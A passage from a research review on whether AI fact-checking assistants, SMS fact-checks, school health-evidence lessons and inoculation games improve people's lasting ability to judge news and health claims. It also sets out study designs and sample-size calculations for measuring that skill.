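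Discernment improved because people doubted false stories more, while their belief in true ones did not clearly change. That looks more like better judgement than general suspicion, although two true stories are too few to rule out a small rise in doubt about true news. People trusted social media slightly less (by 0.08 standard deviations), but their trust in radio and television news did not fall significantly.

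The text messages and the empathetic podcast produced most of the improvement in discernment. The texts' success is surprising because people opened only about 11% of the links, so most recipients saw little more than the conclusions. They still answered questions about how to verify news better than people who got the standard long podcast. Across the formats, people mainly learned to rely on reputable sources and fact-checkers, and not to verify stories by asking other people.

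Of the evidence here, this study comes closest to testing regular verdicts from a reliable source, and it found a small gain in unaided judgement. Participants got their news from the same places as before and did not report checking social media claims significantly more often. They did check more with Africa Check and less with traditional media, and those who got the texts also checked less online. Some people therefore seem to have replaced their own searching with the fact-checker. An AI that answers any question within a minute could cause a much larger shift.

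People who received the fact-checks without the matching quizzes improved little. Bowles and colleagues think the quizzes gave people a reason to pay attention, but doubt that the quizzes themselves taught anything, since participants never learned the right answers and the formats had different effects even though their quizzes were the same. The quizzes may still have helped, because trying to recall something is practice. The final survey came at the end of the six months, so it can't show how long the gain lasts after the messages stop.

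### Lessons and a podcast on health claims

The Ugandan trials tested people again a year later. In *Effects of the Informed Health Choices primary school intervention*, Nsangi, Semakula and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 120 primary schools either to teach nine 80-minute lessons in one term or to carry on as usual. The lessons used a comic-book story, exercises and class activities to teach 12 ideas about evidence to children aged 10 to 12. Two of these ideas were that one person's experience is a poor guide to whether a treatment works, and that a fair comparison needs groups that are alike to begin with. At the end of term, 10,183 children took a 24-question test, and 6,787 took it again a year later.

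Semakula, Nsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of the Informed Health Choices podcast*, randomly assigned 675 parents of children at these schools to hear either a 13-part podcast teaching nine such ideas or ordinary public health announcements. Research assistants visited each week to play them two episodes. 561 parents took the first test and 523 took the second.

In a later project, older students, averaging nearly 16 years old, took ten 40-minute lessons. *Effects of the informed health choices secondary school intervention after 1 year* (Chesire, Mugisha and colleagues, 2024) combined the project's three trials, which covered 244 schools and 11,344 students in Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda. About 73% of the students took the second test.

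| Average score | Just after: taught / control | Lead, in points | A year later: taught / control | Lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary pupils, lessons | 62.4% / 43.1% | 20.0 | 68.7% / 53.0% | 16.7 |
| Secondary students, lessons | 54.1% / 36.7% | 17.5 | 50.7% / 38.8% | 12.3 |
| Parents, podcast | 67.8% / 52.4% | 15.5 | 58.9% / 52.6% | 6.7 |

The leads are the researchers' adjusted estimates, so they differ slightly from the results of simple subtraction. After a year, the primary pupils had kept about five-sixths of their lead, the secondary students about 70%, and the parents only 43%.

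Semakula and colleagues give a smaller figure for the parents' loss, 29%. They subtracted 37%, the score expected from guessing, from the podcast group's score and calculated how far the remainder had fallen. But parents who never heard the podcast also scored well above 37%, which means much of that remainder was knowledge that didn't come from the podcast. The podcast group's lead over the control group is a better measure of what the podcast added, and that lead shrank by more than half.

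The main weakness of the primary school result is that many children missed the second test. In the schools that taught the lessons, 62% of the children took it, compared with 45% in the control schools. Even if the missing control children would all have been top scorers, which is very unlikely, the schools that taught the lessons would still lead by 6.4 points. Scores also rose in the control schools, from barely above guessing to 53%, perhaps because the children were a year older or had seen the test before.

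The primary pupils also did better on an idea the lessons hadn't covered, that a change after a treatment may not be due to the treatment. In the schools with lessons, 36.4% answered both questions on it correctly, compared with 27.3% in the control schools. The gap was smaller than for most of the ideas they had studied, but it suggests that some of the learning transferred to a new idea. The rest of the questions were designed around what the researchers had taught, and such tests tend to show larger effects than general ones. That is one reason not to compare these gains directly with the much smaller one in South Africa.

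The parents may have lost more because they had no chance to practise. *Development of mass media resources to improve the ability of parents* reports that each podcast episode promised to explain why some claims are trustworthy and others aren't, instead of telling listeners what to choose. So the parents heard the reasoning as well as the conclusions. But they listened alone, for about an hour and a half in total, and did no exercises. The children had about 12 hours of lessons in which they worked through examples and teachers could correct their mistakes. Semakula and colleagues also suggest that adults find it harder than children to replace old habits of thought. The trials didn't test the lessons on parents or the podcast on children, so they can't separate the effect of age from the effects of practice and teaching time.

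Students who do well on a test may not judge claims better in daily life, so Chesire and colleagues asked ten randomly chosen students per school to describe a health claim they had met in the past week. Among those who correctly identified what the claim was based on, 61.6% of the taught students judged its reliability correctly, compared with 41.8% of the control students. This comparison is weaker evidence than the test scores because it leaves out everyone who got an earlier step wrong. The lessons also made little difference to the reasons students gave for following or ignoring the advice. Most students in both groups cited personal experience, which the lessons had warned against relying on.

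### Lateral reading and games about manipulation

The Ugandan lessons teach people to judge the reasoning behind a claim, while training in lateral reading teaches them to look up its source elsewhere, as Wineburg and McGrew's fact-checkers did. The two skills are useful for different claims. A child who knows that anecdotes are weak evidence can doubt a herbal cure without looking anything up, but may need to look up a convincing photograph of a flood to find out that it is five years old.

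Lateral reading is closer to the work that an AI checker takes over, and the same routine works on most news topics. But the South African participants learned more about how to verify claims without reporting that they did it more often, so training also has to change what people do when nobody is testing them.

Inoculation games teach people to recognise manipulation instead. They give players a weakened dose of a misleading technique, which, like a vaccine, is meant to help them resist it later. In *Bad News*, the player builds a fake-news empire using tricks such as impersonating people, stirring up anger and spreading conspiracy theories.

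The games' effects can fade within a couple of months. In one experiment by Maertens and colleagues, people who had played *Bad News* still rated fake headlines as less reliable 13 weeks later than people who had played *Tetris* did. They were also tested immediately after playing and at one and five weeks. In a second experiment, with no test between the first day and week nine, the effect had disappeared by week nine. The repeated tests in the first experiment probably made the effect last longer.

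It is also doubtful whether the games teach people to tell true from false. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five earlier studies of *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, a similar game about COVID-19. Participants had rated news items on a scale, and the reanalysis treated each point on it as a possible cutoff between "true" and "fake". For each cutoff, it plotted the share of true items that people accepted against the share of fake items they accepted.

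The area under the resulting curve is the chance that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen fake one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. Like d′, the area separates skill from a general tendency to doubt. Rating every item one point lower leaves the area unchanged, unless some ratings were already at the bottom of the scale.

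When the true and fake items were comparable, the games made people more likely to call items fake but didn't make them better at telling the two apart. In the largest sample, 1,771 players of *Go Viral!*, the average area under the ROC curve went from 0.89 to 0.90. Some of the original studies were poor tests of this, though. In the two Maertens experiments, only three of the 21 headlines were true, so the estimates of discrimination are rough.

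*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) provided a better test. Four teams of students at the University of Victoria in Canada repeated an earlier *Bad News* experiment with a total of 353 participants and raised the number of true tweets from three to eight. After people played the game, their belief in false tweets fell by 0.58 standard deviations and their belief in true tweets fell by 0.51. One team found a slightly larger effect on false tweets, but across all four teams there was no sign that players got better at telling true tweets from false ones.

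The developers of *Bad News* responded by adding a short exercise after the game, described in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, 2024). In one experiment, players rated headlines, said which manipulation technique each one used, if any, and then learned whether they had been right. In two laboratory experiments with 191 and 321 people, players who got feedback were better a week later at identifying both false and true items than players who didn't. Four further studies without random assignment, run inside the games, also found better discernment, mainly because players recognised more real news.

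This is a good answer to the worry about excessive doubt, but it largely means accepting the criticism of the original games. The comparison group played without feedback, so the result shows what feedback adds to the game but not how much the game contributes beyond feedback alone. Rating a few true and false headlines and seeing the answers might work nearly as well without the game. *Inoculation Theory As A Design Approach To Game-Based Misinformation Interventions* notes that researchers still disagree about what the games change.

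### What an AI checker would have to do

None of these trials involved AI, so we can only infer what they imply for an AI checker. The best evidence of a lasting skill comes from the school lessons, which combined general rules with practice on many examples, correction and weekly repetition. Rules and repetition alone seem to be less effective, since the podcast had both and most of its benefit faded. The game studies are consistent with this, since repeated tests apparently prolonged the effect and feedback improved discernment.

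An ordinary chatbot verdict includes little of what the Uganda lessons provided. It might tell a user that a flood photograph dates from 2019. To teach as those lessons did, the chatbot would also have to state a rule the user could apply again, such as looking for the earliest copy of a picture. It would then have to give the user another picture to check, correct the attempt, and return to the rule some weeks later. Many of the practice items should be true, or users might learn only to be suspicious.

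Trattner has proposed a model of why the user's own attempt should matter. Each time someone checks the evidence, even unsuccessfully, their memory of the relevant rule strengthens by one unit, provided that a correct explanation follows. Reading the explanation without checking first adds only a small fraction of a unit. If that fraction were a tenth, someone would learn as much from one attempt as from reading ten explained verdicts. In the model, a more accurate assistant can also teach people less, because they stop checking its answers. Trattner has only simulated the model so far, and people new to a subject may learn more from explanations than Trattner assumes.

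Time is another obstacle, because a person who used a chatbot for two one-minute checks a day would need about a year to match the children's 12 hours of lessons, even if every minute were practice. Most users also want an answer rather than a lesson. In South Africa, the fact-checks did little for people who had no financial reason to focus on them, and a chatbot that sets exercises would have to hold users' interest without paying them. Schools would be an easier place to start, because the time is already set aside and a teacher can make sure students judge each claim themselves before they see the answer.

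## Assistants that ask questions or show evidence first, compared with assistants that give verdicts

The four-week chatbot study couldn't show whether people learn more from an AI that asks questions than from one that gives answers, but other experiments have compared the two. Some found that an AI's mistakes mislead people less when they have to think before accepting its answer. There is much less evidence that people judge new claims better afterwards. In the two studies that tested this on claims like those in the news, people who had used an assistant that asked questions or showed evidence first did no better than people who had used one that gave verdicts.

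### Thinking before accepting the answer

In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023), 204 people judged whether socially divisive statements were logically valid. One group had no help, another saw explanations from an AI that was always right, and a third saw the relevant information framed as a question. The group that saw questions recognised logically flawed statements better than either of the others. MIT Media Lab's project summary, *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, adds that the questions made people more eager to check other sources.

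A question can work better than a correct explanation because people can accept an explanation without thinking about the argument. Suppose someone argues that crime rose after a new mayor took office, so the mayor caused it. A reader who is asked what else changed that year can find the flaw without knowing anything about the city. To judge most news claims, though, readers need facts that the claims don't contain. The reported gain was also on flawed statements. Questions might make people more suspicious of sound arguments too, which would be a change in response bias (c), so accuracy on valid statements matters just as much.

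Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested whether small obstacles reduce automation bias. Their 199 participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested a replacement, but for a quarter of the meals it picked the wrong ingredient to replace. Some participants saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click to see the suggestion.

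When the AI was wrong, people found the right ingredient 49% of the time with no AI, 8% of the time when they saw its suggestion straight away, and 27% of the time when they faced one of the obstacles. The obstacles reduced automation bias, cutting the share of people who followed the wrong suggestion from 64% to 48%, but people would still have done better on these meals without the AI. The three obstacles didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than simply waiting.

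Across all the meals, people found the right ingredient about equally often with the obstacles (57%) as without them (56%). Since the obstacles helped when the AI was wrong, they must have lowered accuracy when it was right, from about 72% to about 67% based on the averages. At those rates, obstacles would lower overall accuracy if the AI were wrong less than about one time in five. This is a rough estimate, and the small loss could be chance, but it suggests that when a chatbot is usually right, making users think first may help them catch its rare mistakes but also lead them to reject more good answers.

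A chatbot can also prompt people to check its answer after giving it. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar with 477 people, who thought they were helping to test an AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question and got a wrong answer, for instance that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Some people saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, some had to click a button to check the answer, some could choose whether to click one, and some had no way to check.

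The icon alone made no difference. Trust in the chatbot fell only among people who clicked to check. The required button gives better evidence than the optional one, because people who choose to check may already be more doubtful. Nearly half of the people with the optional button used it, which is encouraging, but they had only one answer to check. Because every answer was wrong, the experiment can't show whether checking helps people tell good answers from bad ones or just makes them trust the chatbot less.

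People seem to use evidence when it is easy to reach. *Show me the evidence* (2026) reports that participants relied on the underlying evidence to check an AI's verdict on a claim. They had up to five minutes per claim and were told to set aside what they already knew. People are probably less thorough outside an experiment, as the few links opened in the South African trial suggest.

### Eight styles of advice

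Questions worked much less well on factual claims than on arguments. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *It Matters How You Say It*, had 98 people judge 40 claims as true or false. People first judged each claim alone and could then ask for advice, which they did 77% of the time. The advice came in eight styles. One gave the key facts from Wikipedia, another used the facts to build a step-by-step argument, and a third asked a Socratic question, meant to make people examine their own reasoning.

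Average accuracy rose from 56% before advice to 72% afterwards. The step-by-step argument raised it by about 22 percentage points, and the plain facts also clearly improved it. Sabouri and colleagues call the step-by-step argument the most effective style in one passage and the plain facts the most effective in another. Socratic questions did not significantly improve accuracy, and people took about 18 seconds longer per claim with them than with the plain facts. People still became more confident in their answers after Socratic questions, as they did with every other style.

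One example suggests why the questions failed. For the claim that Phil Knight created the company ASICS, the advice was a single question about how Nike and ASICS are connected, with no follow-up. That question helps someone who knows that Knight co-founded Nike, but not someone who doesn't. A chatbot could continue from the person's reply, as in a real Socratic exchange.

Despite its name, the step-by-step "Scaffold Explanation" is closer to what a good verdict-giving assistant does. For the claim that the Great Wall of China is made of reinforced concrete, the explanation was that the wall had to withstand swords and spears, so it didn't need concrete's strength, and that its builders mostly used stone and packed earth. The reader only has to conclude that the claim is false. The success of this style is therefore evidence for explaining clearly, not for making people reason unaided.

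The comparison between styles is shaky. Each style was paired with only five claims, the same five for every participant. If the claims paired with Socratic questions were unusually hard to advise on, the questions would look worse than they are, and adding more participants wouldn't fix this. Two of the researchers wrote the advice by hand, so the results also depend on how well they wrote in each style. News readers rarely find out whether they judged a claim correctly, but participants were told after every answer, which let them work out within a few claims how far to trust a style.

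Of the 40 claims, 26 were false, so someone who called everything false would have scored 65%, compared with the 56% people scored before advice. Advice full of deliberate absurdities, such as a description of noble gases as generous and upper-class, raised accuracy by about 18 points and did no worse than the plain facts. Because most claims were false, the absurd advice may have raised accuracy by making people more suspicious of everything, without making them better at telling true claims from false ones (d′). Sabouri and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and call the study exploratory.

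### What people learned from advice about meals

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested how well people did after the AI's help was removed. Participants saw pairs of meals and chose the one with more fat, protein, fibre or carbohydrate. Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados contain a lot of fat. Each fact came up three times in different meals, first without help, then with it, and then without it again.

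The researchers scored learning as the share of the possible improvement that people achieved:

(later score − first score) / (1 − first score)

Someone who went from 50% to 75% would score 0.5. If people got worse, the researchers divided by the first score instead. The table gives the average learning scores. Each experiment compared one form of AI help with two kinds of feedback that people got after answering without AI. One told them only whether they were right, and the other added the same explanation the AI gave.

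| Form of AI help | Learning from the AI | Learning from "right" or "wrong" alone | Learning from "right" or "wrong" plus explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation, shown first (251 people) | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Own choice first, then recommendation and explanation (268 people) | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.35 |
| Explanation without a recommendation (221 people) | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.32 |

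All three forms of AI help improved people's choices while they had it. But when the AI recommended a meal, people learned no more than they did from just hearing whether they were right, even if they had made their own choice first. They learned more when the AI only gave them a relevant fact, such as that avocados are fatty, and left them to work out which meal to choose. The researchers repeated this last experiment with new participants and found the same pattern.

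The idea came partly from research on navigation aids. Gajos and Mamykina cite a study in which Dey and colleagues compared two map displays. Both showed people where they were, and one also had arrows showing when to turn. People found their way equally well with either display, but learned more about the area without the arrows.

These experiments are good evidence that a recommendation can stop people from using the explanation next to it, but they aren't yet evidence of a lasting skill. Paid participants typically finished the test in about six minutes, so the final questions came soon after the help. Those questions also relied on facts people had just seen. Learning that avocados are fatty helps with the next meal containing avocado, but few facts used to check one news claim will settle another. The AI was always right, so the experiments don't show what happens when an explanation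 is wrong.

People may still learn while getting an AI's recommendation if the explanation addresses their likely mistake. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 628 people. The AI predicted what a person would probably choose and explained how its own choice differed. People later made better decisions without the AI after these contrastive explanations than after explanations that only justified the AI's choice, and their decisions with the AI were no less accurate. According to Trattner, the task was recommending exercise and the improvement was measured in an immediate test.

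For news, an ordinary explanation might say that a photograph of a flood dates from 2019. A contrastive explanation could add that the photograph is genuine and only the caption is false. This would correct the reader's assumption that a genuine picture makes a story true, which could mislead them about other pictures too. Nobody seems to have tested whether this works for news, and a chatbot would first have to infer correctly why a reader believed the claim.

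### New claims a week or more later

*Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the closest tests of whether scaffolding builds skill in judging news. The fact-checking assistant it tests, also called Althea, has two modes. Summary mode gives a verdict with supporting sources. In exploratory mode, users choose what to examine, such as the source, earlier fact-checks or the arguments on each side, and give a provisional judgement as they go.

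The researchers randomly assigned 640 US adults to one of the two modes or to read unrelated news. Later they recruited 321 more people, who checked claims themselves using any websites or tools they liked. Everyone judged claims as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence. About ten days later, they judged new claims without Althea.

| Group | Accuracy just after the session | Accuracy on new claims ten days later |
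|---|---|---|
| Verdict with sources | 84.0% | 60.8% |
| Guided exploration | 83.5% | 58.7% |
| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 61.4% |
| Searching for themselves (recruited later) | 73.2% | 77.1% |

Both modes of Althea helped a great deal at first, but neither left people better at judging new claims than reading unrelated news did. Accuracy was about 2 points lower after guided exploration than after verdicts. The reported test statistic implies a 95% interval from about 10 points lower to 6 points higher, so a modest benefit from guided exploration is still possible. People who used guided exploration reported using more ways of checking claims, but they were no more accurate.

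People in the verdict group did about as well on new claims as people who had read unrelated news, so a single session of verdicts doesn't seem to have weakened their judgement. The session lasted only about 14 minutes, though, and daily use could have different effects.

Churina and colleagues don't make it entirely clear whether the exploratory mode gave a verdict. They say in their introduction that it didn't, but in their discussion that participants received one after reviewing the evidence. If participants did receive one, the study compared an early verdict with a late one, and an assistant that never gave a verdict might have taught people more.

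People who searched for themselves did far better than everyone else on the new claims, and the researchers conclude that only unaided practice worked. That may be right, but this group joined the study separately, and only 46% of them came back, compared with 67% of the group that read unrelated news. Dropout alone probably can't explain the gap. If the searchers had returned at the same rate as the news group, the additional people would have had to average about 28% correct to bring the searchers down to the news group's level, which is below the 33% expected from guessing among three answers.

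A bigger worry is that these participants may have searched again in the follow-up, which was meant to be done without tools. They had spent the first session looking claims up, and nearly all the claims had published fact-checks online. If some of them looked up the new claims out of habit, their 77% would partly reflect that habit, which is useful, rather than a better ability to judge claims without help.

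Trattner describes the other test, in which 552 US adults practised judging ten health claims. In the answer-first version, the AI gave its verdict and explanation before people judged the claim. In the evidence-first version, people saw the evidence and committed to a judgement before the AI gave its verdict. A third group practised with sources and no AI. After a median of eight days, 474 people returned and judged 16 new claims using cards that summarised the evidence.

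The evidence-first group did not do better. The odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds of a correct answer, was 0.791 (95% interval 0.624 to 1.002), where 1 means no difference. Trattner doesn't say outright which group comes first in the ratio, but the wording implies that values below 1 favour answer-first. On that reading, if the answer-first group got 70% of claims right, the evidence-first group would have got about 65% (interval about 59% to 70%).

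Results from the first session fit this reading. On four claims judged without the AI at the end of that session, the evidence-first group got 64.3% right and the answer-first group 69.2%, an odds ratio of about 0.80. If this reading is correct, the delayed result nearly rules out an evidence-first advantage in this study, and seeing the evidence first may even have been slightly worse. The result doesn't show that the two versions were equivalent, because a test of whether they came within five points of each other was inconclusive. The study also had no group that went without practice, so it can't show whether either version taught people anything.

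The result is more surprising because the test included evidence cards, which I would expect to favour people who had practised weighing evidence before seeing an answer. The answer-first group may have learned from seeing correct verdicts and explanations while they read the evidence, much as beginners in mathematics learn from worked examples. Ten claims may also have been too few for the extra effort to help.

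### One claim and two ways of answering it

One of Trattner's example claims shows how much a scaffolding assistant can change at once. The claim is that a sports drink improves performance in adults who don't exercise regularly, but the only evidence is a trial in trained athletes.

An assistant that gives verdicts would say that the evidence is insufficient, because the trial's participants were trained athletes and a finding may not hold for people unlike those studied. This answer is correct, takes about ten seconds to read, and includes a rule that applies to many other claims. But the user can accept it without thinking about the trial.

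A scaffolding assistant might start by showing a summary of the trial and asking whether it supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open. Suppose the user says it supports the claim, because the athletes who had the drink did better than those who had a placebo. The assistant asks who took part. The user looks again, notices that they were all trained athletes, and changes the answer to "leaves it open". The assistant then confirms the answer and states the rule.

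The assistant could also ask which change would make the trial relevant to the claim: using younger athletes, running it for ten weeks instead of eight, or recruiting adults who don't exercise. Trattner calls a task like this "check-requiring" because users can't get the answer by copying the verdict, even a correct one. A week later, the assistant could test whether the user had learned the rule by presenting a claim about a reading app for adults when the app's only trial was in children.

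In this exchange, the assistant delays its verdict, makes the user commit to an answer, asks a question, gives a hint and tells the user whether they were right. Most studies change several of these features together, so a good or bad result for "scaffolding" rarely shows which feature caused it.

Committing to an answer first doesn't seem to be enough. It was one of the obstacles that reduced automation bias in the carbohydrate experiment, but Gajos and Mamykina found that it didn't help people learn, and Trattner's evidence-first group had to commit too. People who have answered can still take the AI's verdict and skip the explanation.

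Questions probably help when people have the information they need to answer them. Danry's participants could find the flaw in the statement itself, while many of Sabouri's had no way of knowing how Nike and ASICS are connected. In the sports-drink exchange, asking who took part works only because the summary of the trial is on the screen. Hints may also help because they supply some of the missing information, though their effect can't be isolated in the results from the hint-giving mathematics tutor.

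Feedback may matter more than any of these. In two conditions of the second meal experiment, people made their own choice and then saw the same explanation. They learned a good deal when they were also told whether they were right, but not when the explanation was presented as advice from an AI that was "right most of the time" and they could change their answer. People may read an explanation more carefully once they know they have made a mistake. Gajos and Mamykina also suggest that people may have paid less attention because the explanation came from an AI.

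A chatbot can't easily give this kind of feedback on breaking news, because it may be wrong itself. It could do so for older claims that fact-checkers have settled. Althea's participants practised on such claims, but the researchers never told them which were true, even in the debriefing after the first session. That may be one reason the exploratory mode taught them so little.

How closely the test matched the practice could also explain the mixed results. The later meal questions used the same facts as the practice questions, while Althea's new claims had little in common with the old ones beyond the need to weigh sources. Scaffolding may teach a specific fact or rule fairly well without making someone better at judging whatever appears in their feed.

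### Time, preference and who benefits

An extra 18 seconds per check adds up to less than four hours a year for someone who checks two claims a day. But one of Sabouri's participants preferred advice with "no additional questions", and a free chatbot that always asks them may lose users to one that gives answers directly.

The evidence that people dislike scaffolding is weaker than some summaries suggest. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) says that in earlier research, people often found the most effective obstacles frustrating, complex or cumbersome. In the carbohydrate experiment, people did rate the system as more complex when it had obstacles. But their rating for wanting to use it often was 3.62 on a five-point scale with obstacles and 3.78 without, which wasn't a significant difference. The trade-off that Buçinca and colleagues report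 rests partly on correlations showing that people who liked or trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong.

Sabouri's participants ranked Socratic questions about as highly as the plain facts, and Althea's users found the exploratory mode about as engaging as the summary. Some people would rather not have a verdict at all. One of Althea's users, who works in the media, said of the assistant, "I want it to fetch the documents so I can read them." However, all of these people were study participants, and most were paid, so they had less reason to give up than someone checking a post in everyday life.

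Whether scaffolding is worth a loss of accuracy depends on how often people use the assistant. Let s be the share of claims that someone takes to it, a the accuracy they lose on those claims because it doesn't simply give the answer, and b the accuracy they gain on all the others. They come out ahead when

(1 − s) × b > s × a

If scaffolding lowered accuracy by 10 points on the claims people check with the assistant, someone who checks one claim in 50 would need to gain only about 0.2 points on the rest to make up for it, while someone who checks half would need to gain the full 10. This favours scaffolding for occasional users, but they also get the least practice from it. Althea's exploratory mode barely lowered accuracy during the session, but the extra effort it required brought no measurable gain afterwards.

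The benefits may also go mainly to people who already like to think things through. In Gajos and Mamykina's study, when the AI gave only explanations, participants who enjoyed mental effort more had an average learning score of 0.39, compared with 0.26 for the others. Sabouri and colleagues suggest offering Socratic questions as a "reflection mode" that users can switch on. That would avoid annoying users who don't want the questions, but the people most likely to accept verdicts without thinking are probably also the least likely to switch it on.

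Contrastive explanations would avoid much of this problem, because users still get their answer at once and read only an extra sentence or two, which takes less effort than answering a series of questions. These explanations also improved people's unaided decisions in one large experiment. For a chatbot that people use by choice, they may be a more realistic first step than withholding the verdict.

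## How to measure long-run effects on users' skill

Nobody seems to have tested whether asking a chatbot about the news for months changes how well people judge news on their own. Rani and colleagues followed people for four weeks but had no comparison group without AI. Churina and colleagues included such a group, but their participants used the assistant for only one session. The most detailed plan for a better study is a 2026 protocol by Trattner.

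### What practice leaves behind and what the tool adds

The protocol separates two quantities that are easy to confuse. The Epistemic Transfer Effect, or ETE, compares how well people do later, without the AI, after different kinds of practice:

ETE = later unaided accuracy after practice c − later unaided accuracy after practice k

Here c could mean checking claims with a chatbot, and k could mean checking them without one. In symbols, ETE(c, k) = E[Y(c) − Y(k)], where Y is accuracy on the later test and E is the average over the people and claims the study is about. Everyone takes the test after the same delay and with the same resources. A test that allows web searches measures a different skill from one that allows no outside resources, so researchers must say which kind they used.

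Tool-Removal Cost, or TRC, is the difference the tool makes right after practice:

TRC = current accuracy with the tool − current accuracy without it

TRC(c) = E[Z(c, 1) − Z(c, 0)], where Z(c, 1) and Z(c, 0) are people's accuracy with and without the tool, measured just after practice c.

The name is misleading, as Trattner admits, because TRC doesn't measure a loss of skill. Take two groups who now get 70% of claims right alone and 90% with a chatbot. The first group used to get 60% right alone and the second 80%. Both have a TRC of 20 points, although the first has improved and the second has got worse.

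### Four groups and a delayed test

Trattner would randomly assign people to four groups:

| Group | What people do during practice |
|---|---|
| Answer-first AI | See the AI's verdict and explanation, then judge the claim |
| Evidence-first AI | See the evidence and judge the claim, then see the same verdict and explanation |
| Active practice | Check similar claims with the same sources but no AI |
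| No additional practice | Spend the same time on something unrelated |

All participants first judge some claims without AI to establish a baseline, then practise. Straight afterwards, those in the AI groups judge more claims, with a random draw deciding when they have the AI, to measure TRC. A week or two later, all participants judge new claims without AI to measure ETE.

Churina and colleagues' follow-up shows why the claims have to be new. On claims repeated from the first session, people who had used the AI still did 8 or 9 points better than people who had read unrelated news, but they had no advantage on new claims. If it had tested only the repeated claims, the study would have appeared to show a lasting gain in skill.

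Trattner also suggests varying how much the new claims differ from the practised ones. Someone who has practised on health claims could judge another health claim with similar evidence, then one with a different kind of evidence, then a political claim that requires the same checking method. To measure whether people catch an AI's mistakes, researchers also have to include claims that the AI gets wrong.

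Trattner's worked example shows why the study needs two groups without AI, one that practises and one that doesn't. Suppose people who practised with AI later get 70% of claims right, the same as the active-practice group, while the no-practice group gets 60%. ETE is then zero against active practice and +10 points against no practice. If TRC is 20 points, Trattner calls the result "verification on loan" relative to active practice, meaning the AI helps a lot while people have it but leaves them no better than if they had practised without it. They have still learned something, since they did better than the group that didn't practise.

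Suppose the AI group had scored 55% instead. ETE would be −15 points against active practice, but 10 of those points would be the active group's gain over the no-practice group. The 5-point shortfall against no practice would be the better sign of harm. To call it deskilling, researchers would also have to show that the AI group had fallen below its own starting level, which requires baseline and final tests of known relative difficulty.

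A small study can miss a large effect, so finding no significant difference doesn't show that two groups did equally well. Trattner recommends choosing in advance the smallest difference that would matter, say 5 points, and calling the groups equivalent only if the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely within that margin.

### A removal test with a fixed order

Trattner describes a two-wave study of 552 people that shows how easily a measurement of TRC can go wrong. After practising, people in the two AI groups judged eight more claims, always the first four with the AI and the last four without it. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 69.2% in the answer-first group and from 92.1% to 64.3% in the evidence-first group.

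These falls of about 19 and 28 points look like TRC, but the unaided claims came last, so tiredness or practice could also have affected the scores. If tiredness lowered scores on those last four claims by 5 points, the answer-first group's TRC was about 14 points. If practice raised them by 5 points, it was about 24. The evidence-first group may have fallen further because its version took more effort and left people more tired.

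The researchers shuffled the claims, but people always had the AI first, so tiredness could have affected their unaided judgements more. Randomising when people had the AI would have spread this effect equally across aided and unaided judgements. Even then, an explanation of one claim may help people judge the next, so only the first claim after practice gives a comparison free of this carryover.

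Measuring TRC can also affect results on the later test, because it gives the AI groups extra practice. Trattner suggests letting a random half of each group skip the measurement. The two-wave study had no group without practice. It also gave each participant the same claims as everyone else at a given stage, so a change in accuracy over time could come from differences between the claims used at each stage.

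### How many people a study needs

Trattner gives no standard sample size, because it depends on the effect and on how much people and claims vary. A simple calculation still gives a useful minimum. The number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / D²

where D is the difference to detect and V is the variance of one person's score. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

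Suppose average accuracy is 70%, each person judges 16 claims, and people's true abilities have a standard deviation of 10 points. Differences in ability add 10² = 100 to the variance in scores, and chance adds 70 × 30 / 16, or about 131. With a total variance of 231, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 145 people per group. If 80% return for the delayed test, researchers have to recruit about 182 per group, or 728 for all four.

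This is a minimum, because it ignores differences between claims. Practice with AI might help people judge a doctored photograph but not a misleading statistic. Suppose its effect varies from claim to claim with a standard deviation of 10 points, and everyone gets the same 16 claims. The average effect on those claims could easily differ by 2.5 points from the average effect on claims in general, however many people take part. Under these assumptions, no number of participants would give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference. If each person's 16 claims were drawn from a pool of 160, about 180 people per group would be enough.

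Showing that AI does no harm can take far more people. With the same V, it would take about 160 people per group to show that a difference is smaller than 5 points, and about 990 to show that it is smaller than 2 points. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* recommends planning for effects of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations in ordinary use, which it says takes thousands of people. If each person judges 16 claims, effects of that size would be about 1.5 to 3 points of accuracy.

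### Whether an assistant that seems infallible teaches less

ETE can show that practice with AI changed people's skill, but it can't show why. In October 2026 Trattner proposed an explanation called Verification Learning Theory. It covers a narrow setting, in which people judge a claim against supplied evidence with an AI's verdict in view, then read a correct explanation from another source. The theory includes the model of learning from one's own checks described earlier, and adds an equation for how likely people are to check in the first place:

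q = T + (1 − T) × h(r, s, e)

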